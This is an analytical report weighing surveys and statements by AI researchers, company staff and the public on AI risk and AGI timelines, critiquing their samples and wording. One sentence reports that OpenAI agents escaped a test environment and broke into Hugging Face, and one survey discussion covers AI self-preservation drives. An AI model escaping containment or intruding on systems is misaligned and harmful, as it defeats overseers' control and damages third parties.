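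So AI safety activists did not produce the 5% median by flooding the survey. The test is much less informative about the opposite problem, that people who find such questions foolish may not have responded, because removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't add those people to it.

Of the people who answered at least one question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 95% reached the end. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, most of them probably before the first mention of extinction on the third page. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the relevant question had been among the least concerned, the median answer would still have been 5%.

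The remaining people never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why through a link, and 12 did. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as advocacy for slowing AI. Twelve people can't represent some 18,000, but their answers show that some people decline for this reason.

The response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, which is another reason for caution about the latest change. If unconcerned researchers lost interest in answering, average worry would have risen without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts also removed the responses of 472 people it had invited by mistake, 23% of the total. This is a smaller concern because the removal had a stated reason, although AI Impacts had itself criticised a rival survey for apparently excluding 20%.

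AI Impacts suggests paying some people far more than $50, which would be a good way to settle much of this. If it offered $500 each to a few hundred randomly chosen researchers, many more of them should answer. If their answers matched the other respondents', the nine-tenths who did not respond would be much less worrying.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some also required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, which is awkward for a researcher who doubts it.

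AI Impacts answers that half of its respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and that four different questions about catastrophe gave similar medians. That is decent evidence that no single wording created the result. But all four questions suggest a terrible outcome and ask for a number, so their agreement can't show what researchers would say unprompted.

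Dietterich's complaint about assuming HLMI applies to the question on its long-run effects, but not to the general question on extinction or disempowerment, where someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0%. His refusal is also a documented case of the nonresponse problem, since a prominent researcher declined to take part because of his opinion of the survey's subject.

People may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an earlier study by other researchers, one group saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages.

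AI Impacts says it knows of only one time this has happened, and that someone who means 0.0001% but wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. The second point is a convincing reply to the idea that rounding explains the answers, but a percentage box may still nudge people towards ordinary-sounding percentages, and lightning examples may nudge them towards minute ones. Neither should change a stable belief by a factor of a million. Many researchers probably do feel that the risk isn't negligible, but don't have a number in mind until they have to give one in a survey.

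Some critics suspect that AI Impacts tilts the survey to please funders who worry about AI. AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. In 2022 it also sent invitations under different institutional names and logos. The response rates showed no clear pattern, though Grace admits this was not a careful experiment.

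### Missing company researchers and old data

Frontier AI companies publish less than they used to at the six venues. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented. Those researchers see the most capable systems first, so their underrepresentation matters more for the forecast dates than one would expect from their numbers.

Leaving out company researchers who don't publish probably makes the surveys' forecasts later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI. The interviews suggest the direction of the effect, but 25 are too few to estimate its size. Company researchers also have reasons to believe in fast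 progress, including the value of their shares, so adding them wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

The shortage probably matters less for the catastrophe questions. In 2023 AI Impacts compared respondents in industry with those in academia, and the median answer in both groups was at least 5%. But "industry" includes many firms that don't train frontier models.

The data were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the HLMI date had moved five years in the 14 months between the last two waves. Researchers could have become more sceptical since then as easily as more impressed, so the trend can't simply be extended to a date in the 2030s. More recently, in October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and nearly 40% thought companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează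 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That is close to the 34% in AI Impacts' survey, although the sample is very small and the question different. Expert panels that forecast repeatedly, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, can also show changes sooner.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The paper on the 2023 wave warns that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". The survey results support this warning. Changing the definition moved the 2024 date by 56 years, and individual researchers disagree so much that most of them must be badly wrong, whatever happens.

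The history of the series suggests a more specific fault, which is that researchers may have repeatedly underestimated progress. The HLMI date has moved earlier all three times. If researchers as a group took proper account of the evidence at each point, new information would be as likely to push the next forecast later as earlier. But three moves in one direction could easily be luck (the chance of all three being earlier is 1 in 8 if each direction is equally likely), and the respondents were partly different each time.

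AI Impacts accepts that its forecasts are rough. It argues that governments have to act on some view of the future whether or not anyone can forecast it well, and that a large group of informed people may guess better than whichever adviser a government happens to consult. This is a reasonable defence of running the surveys, though no one has shown that these respondents foresee social change better than other well-informed people.

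Its other argument doesn't depend on researchers' skill at forecasting. In the 2024 wave, about 760 published researchers (51% of 1,489) put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 10% or more. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, those 760 would still contradict the old reassurance that nobody who works in AI is worried about it destroying humanity.

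## Other evidence from researchers and company staff

When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. The same person could give both answers, because someone can think the danger is real and still worry more about something else.

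Staff at frontier AI companies have given some of the starkest warnings. The evidence about their views comes from people who chose to sign a letter, give an interview or speak out, so it doesn't show what share of staff are worried, but it does show that the worry goes well beyond a few individuals.

### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used an online repository of research papers to randomly select 99,516 authors of AI papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed these researchers in June and July 2024 without offering payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysis includes only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. About three-quarters of the 4,260 worked at universities or research organisations.

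The question about their main worry was open, and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team then sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. These are some of them:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
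| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

With so many categories, no single worry was likely to get a large share. The result for existential risk also depends on how the team defined the categories. A researcher who wrote about AI that doesn't share human values would count under "alignment and control", even if they had extinction in mind. The last five rows add up to 12.0%, or somewhat less if some answers fall into two of them. Even this more generous estimate of how many worry most about powerful AI itself is only about one in eight. By comparison, nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse by people.

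Concern about jobs, the worry closest to machines replacing people, ranked fourth. People in companies named it slightly more often (9%) than people in universities (7%).

In the same survey, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). About half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, though the questionnaire didn't define it. Those who thought so were more likely than others to name existential risk as their main worry, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps people who think AGI will come anyway see less point in waiting, or different people within the group may hold the two views.

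### Why closed questions give higher numbers

A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and will almost certainly flood elections with fake videos might still say misinformation when asked for one main worry. If the UCL and AI Impacts samples held the same opinions, about 14 in 15 of the people who saw at least a 10% risk of extinction would have named something else as their main worry.

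O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, because they think a number obscures how uncertain and divided researchers are. That's a fair complaint about the headlines, which often present a median guess as a scientific estimate. But their own question also obscures a lot, because it allows only one worry per person and doesn't measure how strong that worry is or what the person thinks of other dangers.

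Karanam, a member of the team, goes further than the data allow in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". By the same reasoning, 93% of researchers would be unconcerned about jobs and 95% unconcerned about bias. The survey is good evidence that extinction isn't the first thing on most researchers' minds, and therefore that a newspaper reader would get the wrong idea of what they usually worry about. But it isn't evidence that researchers think the risk is negligible.

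Experts spread their answers widely even when they choose from a list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three of 24 risk areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the experts, while 23.5% picked power centralisation. If everyone had picked at random, each area would have got about 12.5%. So a low share for any one danger is normal in this kind of question.

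### The AAAI panel on scaling and AGI

A panel of 24 experienced researchers assessed the state of the field in a March 2025 report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They also surveyed 475 people, 53% in North America and 67% in academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Another 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

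The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training similar systems with more data and computing power. The Decoder's headline presented this as a finding about language models, but the question covered all current approaches. Respondents who gave this answer could still expect a new method to produce AGI within a few years.

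Most respondents (77%) preferred to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly, which is the companies' goal. But 70% also opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until there is a way to fully control such systems.

Respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on, so these percentages may come from far fewer than 475 people. For example, 31% took the questions about AI with a physical body, such as robots (AAAI, 2025). In the chapter on ethics and safety, most of the published percentages (such as 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88%) fit a total of exactly 160 people. If about as many answered the AGI questions, the margin of error from chance alone would be nearly 8 points. The 76% would still be a clear majority, but only of the people who chose AGI as a topic.

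Later in 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced its "automated research intern". Neither event proves the 76% wrong, because companies have changed their training methods as well as their scale, and the survey question doesn't specify how much an approach can change and still count as current. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Respondents who opposed a halt in early 2025 hadn't seen anything like that, so the 70% is a poor guide to what they think now.

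### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Most of the AI safety researchers among them came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

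The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown, and they wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted more caution.

The clusters are only tendencies, because many people agreed with statements from both. For example, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can find the warnings exaggerated and still consider the subject serious.

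Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research. One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the term. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

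The evidence for this explanation is weak, for several reasons:

- The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for only about 5% of the differences in opinion.
- Worry could cause familiarity, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.
- Safety researchers know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job, so a few of them could produce much of the correlation.

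Field also ran an experiment, but it didn't support the explanation. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, three with warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. None clearly changed their views. The texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. An hour of argument did change many newcomers' views at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, but those newcomers had chosen to attend.

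The comparisons between professions are even weaker. Field's published percentages are consistent with a total of 86 people, including 14 in industry and 8 in AI safety. One additional sceptical engineer could change the industry figure by 7 points.

### The Cybernews survey

The newest survey is also one of the smallest. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people online who had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, whether or not other scientists had reviewed the papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech gives these shares:

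| | Already exists | Within two years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 22.3% | 24.3% | 3.9% |
| AI that improves itself with little human help | 26.2% | 21.4% | 2.9% |

Nearly half therefore thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within two years. However, 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. The AAAI survey found stronger doubts about scaling, although the questions and samples differ.

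Among respondents, 39.2% wanted development of the most advanced AI to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) combines the first two groups and reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping.

The survey is not enough evidence to conclude that researchers have turned against the race. The sum is 54.9%, and with 103 respondents the margin of error is almost 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 65% even if Cybernews had drawn a perfect random sample. Playtech reports how many people answered but not how many Cybernews invited, so readers can't work out a response rate. The survey also ran only weeks after the warnings of September, when worried researchers had an unusual reason to reply. A news site gains from a striking result,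 so readers have reason to want more detail about its methods than a university would have to give.

About 44% of the respondents were in Europe and 21% in North America, where most frontier companies are based. This mix could greatly affect the results if opinions differ between continents, but the sample of 22 North Americans is too small to tell whether opinions differ.

The survey does help show how much the list of answers matters. When asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 20.4% of respondents chose AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, behind human misuse of AI (37.9%) and its wider effects on society, such as concentrated power (28.2%). In the UCL survey, only one in eight named powerful AI itself as their main worry. Concern may have grown in two years, but respondents can also choose a danger from a short list without having to think of it themselves.

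### Interviews about automating AI research

Surveys of published authors miss many of the people who build the most advanced systems. Field and colleagues interviewed some of them for their 2026 study of AI that does AI research. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were in academia, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. The employers included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

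Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would multiply other dangers by speeding up everything AI can do, and that regulators might not keep up. Six raised the loss of jobs or human relevance. A professor in China predicted that once people become the bottleneck in research, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

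The study is useful for the reasons participants gave, but its figure of 20 in 25 doesn't generalise to AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had never thought about AI automating research were unlikely to be included.

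Participants disagreed on three main points. The first was how hard automation will be. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas. Many of them thought that having or recognising a good idea was harder than writing the code to test it.

They also disagreed about secrecy. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems to themselves. But in the detailed results, only half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep the systems internal, while a fifth expected public release and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. Some thought a company would gain more by using the system than by selling it, while others pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

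Finally, although they agreed that the danger was urgent, they were split over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Sceptics doubted that anyone could define or enforce such limits, and often preferred rules that make companies report what they are doing.

The gap between companies and universities is partly cultural. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to talk about self-improving AI, while one PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff have seen the systems improve at first hand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Academics have seen decades of failed promises, though reviewers also reward them for finding fault.

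### What a count of signatures shows

Far more people have signed open letters about AI than have taken part in any interview study. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares note that the signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three leaders went on building more powerful systems, so signing the statement is weak evidence that someone wants a slower pace.

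The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but anyone could add their name, so the total number of signatures is not a count of experts.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, is more informative about insiders because more than 1,100 AI company employees signed it. A later count was 1,400. Signing could annoy an employer, so each signature is better evidence of real concern than an answer in an anonymous poll. The number of signatures also shows that objections to the pace extend beyond a handful of discontented people.

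But the number can't show what share of staff agree. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 700 of them sign a letter. (These figures are invented.) At least 14% of the staff then support it, if everyone who signed meant it. The true share could be anything from 14% to 100%, because the other 4,300 might include people who:

- disagree with the letter
- agree but fear for their careers
- agree with half of it
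- never saw it

Most people don't answer a survey with a 10% response rate either, but those who do can disagree, whereas a letter records only agreement. More signatures raise the lower limit on the share of employees who agree, but don't change the upper limit. The number of signatures also depends on how long organisers collect names and how hard they try. Measuring the actual share would require asking a random sample of employees, letting them answer anonymously and getting most of them to reply.

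### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew attention partly because he claimed to describe his colleagues' views as well as his own. According to International Business Times, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He also claimed that executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

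Several more senior people gave him some support. Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence do what people intend, though he considers the risk from present chatbots low. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", International Business Times reports. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

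Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a narrower claim. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as believing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He gives no probability of extinction, and outsiders could in principle check his claim by examining the companies' safety measures.

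Coxon and Marks describe what other employees believe without offering data. People tend to know colleagues who think as they do, particularly if they work on safety. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out that a group chosen from the safety field is bound to be more worried than experts in general. An anonymous survey at Anthropic could easily test Marks's claim about senior staff and would be more useful than more quotations.

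The sceptics, such as Yann LeCun, mostly criticise the probability estimates. Hinton thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but he has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is "making a wild guess". That is a good reason to ignore the difference between 10% and 15%, but not to assume the chance is zero, which would also be a guess. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 says that AI systems now in use are not capable of taking control of humanity. Coxon and Hubinger could accept that, because they fear the systems that today's AI may help to build.

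Another critic, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says a slowdown will not happen, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their systems, so he has an obvious financial interest, but his forecast could still be right.

### Do insiders exaggerate the danger or play it down?

An AI company might exaggerate the danger to attract investment, since a machine that could end the world must also be very powerful. An AAAI chapter describes a related suspicion among researchers who study AI's present harms, that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work seem more important and to distract from damage they are already doing. In response, the chapter adds that one can reasonably wonder whether a company benefits from the story that its product will end humanity.

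When a company predicts that its AI will soon outperform people, it gives investors and customers a reason to spend more. According to The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), many researchers dismissed such predictions as marketing. The commercial benefit is much less clear when an employee adds that the same AI may kill everyone, because that gives governments a reason to step in.

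Events in September 2026 count somewhat against the publicity theory. Business Today reports that many investors sold shares and stock prices fell after Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman and Musk backed him. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to offer shares to the public at the time, so they had reason to avoid frightening investors. But the executives may not have foreseen the reaction, and the leading companies could also gain from a slowdown that held back their rivals. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

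Self-interest can also lead staff to play down the risks. An employee with a high salary and valuable shares has a financial incentive to decide that the work is safe enough to continue, and may sincerely believe it. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits this explanation to some extent. But most of those firms probably don't train frontier models, and people who already think AI is safe may be more willing to work in industry.

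Neither motive explains everyone. Coxon had already left his job when he spoke, so his warning didn't help his former employer's sales, although it did make him well known. Hubinger criticised the state of his own company's plans while still working there. The motives of an executive who warns of disaster and keeps building are harder to judge. Amodei says a careful company does more good in the lead than out of the race. He may be sincere, but someone who simply wanted to win would give the same explanation.

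The best available test of what company staff believe is what they say anonymously. Field and colleagues promised their participants anonymity, which removed most of the incentive to seek publicity and much of the reason to fear their employers. Researchers at frontier companies still took self-improving AI seriously and described regular discussions of it at work. A publicity campaign is therefore an unlikely explanation for their views, but seven current employees is a very small sample, and they could be sincere but wrong. A larger study could ask the same staff the same questions both by name and anonymously. Calmer anonymous answers would support the critics who suspect hype, and more alarmed ones would support Coxon.

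## Studies that put the same questions to experts and the public

AI experts are far more hopeful than the public about what AI will do for society, even when both groups answer the same questions. But in a 2026 survey, experts also thought AI was more likely to cause a major disaster by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, while the public gave 35%.

Four projects have asked experts and the public the same questions. This avoids a problem with comparing a national poll to a separate survey of researchers, where a difference in wording can look like a difference in opinion. Each project has its own rule for who counts as an expert.

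### Pew's two surveys

The largest of these comparisons is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its random panel in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024 and searching for their email addresses. The experts had to confirm that they lived in the US and that their work or research related to AI.

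The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so someone who had presented a study of biased hiring software could qualify alongside someone who trains language models. That mix is reasonable for questions about AI's effects on society, but it probably makes the group less technical than AI Impacts' respondents. Pew did not weight the experts' answers and warns that the results represent only those who responded.

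| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Expect a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
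| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

Indecision among the public explains little of the gap between the two groups. A third of adults were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, but among people who gave a view, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected a benefit. That gap is 48 points, compared with 52 when the undecided are included. On excitement and concern, 38% of each group chose neither side. Most of the remaining experts were more excited than concerned, while most of the remaining public were more concerned than excited.

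At least 12% of experts expect AI both to improve how people work and to reduce the amount of work, since the shares who gave each answer add up to 112%. These experts may have been thinking of the people who keep their jobs. Someone who fears losing a job would be unlikely to call the effect on how people work positive.

Experts and the public agreed more about particular occupations. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more of each expected fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. They disagreed about truck drivers, with 62% of experts and 33% of the public expecting job losses. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, although fewer than half of either group did.

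Although experts are hopeful about AI, they and the public both worry more that the government will regulate it too little than too much. Only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to be good for elections, and few expected it to be good for news.

### Differences among Pew's experts

Male experts are much more optimistic about AI than female experts. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The gap was much smaller among the public, at 22% of men and 12% of women. Male experts were also more likely to be mainly excited about AI (53%, compared with 30% of female experts) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81%, compared with 64%).

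Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The 39% is striking because these experts were judging businesses like their own, even if many of them work for firms that don't train frontier models.

All of this dates from 2024, before OpenAI announced its automated research intern and before the warnings and security incidents of 2026. Pew has since found that the share of the public who are mainly concerned has barely changed, while the share who expect fewer jobs has risen. It has not published a newer survey of experts, but another organisation has questioned a panel of experts repeatedly.

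### A panel that makes forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Early on, the panel had about 340 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

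Most of that public group were especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier research. The institute weights them to match the national population, but they are still people who like answering questions about the future. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years. In Pew's random sample, the share was 17%. Experts gave nearly the same answer in both projects (57.5% in the institute's and 56% in Pew's), so the gap between experts and the public was about 16 points in the institute's surveys and 39 in Pew's.

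The smaller gap is probably not due to a change in opinion over time, because national polls found no surge of optimism between 2024 and 2026. Part of the difference could come from the answer options. Pew let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad or that they weren't sure, and the institute's published summary gives only the positive share. The rest probably comes from who was on the panel.

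Even these engaged members of the public expect less from AI than experts do. In the first three surveys, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases, more in 21%, and about the same in 9%. For example, experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%. Experts thought AI would assist with 18% of working hours that year, and the public thought 10%.

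Experts also disagree a great deal with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The most optimistic quarter thought AI-discovered medicines would account for at least half of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter thought 10% at most. Nearly all the forecasts implied much slower progress than company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

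### The panel's forecasts for AGI

The panel's latest AGI forecasts come from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition of AGI covers replacing people in office work, but not in physical jobs such as plumbing. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks that don't require physical work. It also can't cost more than five times as much as the human labour.

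The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert thought it would be in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. An expert who accepts all of these medians would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% × 75%). The chance would reach 50% some time in the late 2050s.

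Experts still seem to expect too little. In the same survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the record measured by the testing organisation METR was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the public predicted 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

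In an earlier forecasting tournament, too, specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, although both groups were clearly more accurate overall than educated members of the public. These results don't show that experts also underestimate AI's effects on the economy, because a model can pass a test years before companies reorganise their work around it.

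### Predicting what other panellists will say

For LEAP, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures independently. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant that falls short of transforming society. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. This is one of LEAP's best-known results, but it turned out that the experts had answered a different question.

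Readers noticed that it had instead asked what percentage of panellists will choose each scenario as the best match when the institute asks them at the end of 2030. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since a pollster who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is then:

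0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

A second expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of his colleagues to call it rapid. He should answer 25%, although he sees no chance of rapid progress. His answer is almost the same as the first expert's, even though they hold very different beliefs.

The institute accepted the criticism in November 2025 and corrected its wording. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and 28% the slow one. It defended the question itself, saying that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, and that counting panellists' votes provides the agreed outcome needed to score a forecast. The institute also said that several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings, and the critics acknowledged that their criticism concerned only one of the 18 questions.

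Those are good reasons to include such a question, but the correction can't fix the answers. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question as asking for his own probability. Others presumably did the same, so the 23% mixes two kinds of answer in unknown proportions. Asking panellists for both their own probability and the expected vote would have avoided this.

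Critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. Someone who expects much less than that has no scenario to choose, and could be led to think that this much progress would be slow.

The AGI forecasts of 2026 also depend on what panellists will agree on, but the institute asked for the probability that a majority will agree that AGI has arrived, which is closer to what readers assume. The answers can still differ from what panellists believe about the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks his colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2050.

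### Similar forecasts, different policies

Experts and the public can make similar predictions about AI and still disagree about what should be done. The clearest example is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. The questions were about whether AI systems will be able to perceive and feel, so that there is "something it is like" to be one.

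| Median chance that such a system exists | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

When the team asked for dates instead, both groups gave 2050 as the year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience reaches 50%. That version had no "never" option, which may have produced earlier dates. After combining the two formats, the team found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts. In a separate question, the public gave a median chance of 25% that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with 10% among researchers.

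Their views on what to do were much further apart:

| | AI researchers: agree / disagree | Public: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% / 59% | 41% / 31% |
| Governments should regulate them now | 41% / 40% | 66% / – |
| Governments should ban them | – / 66% | 31% / 41% |

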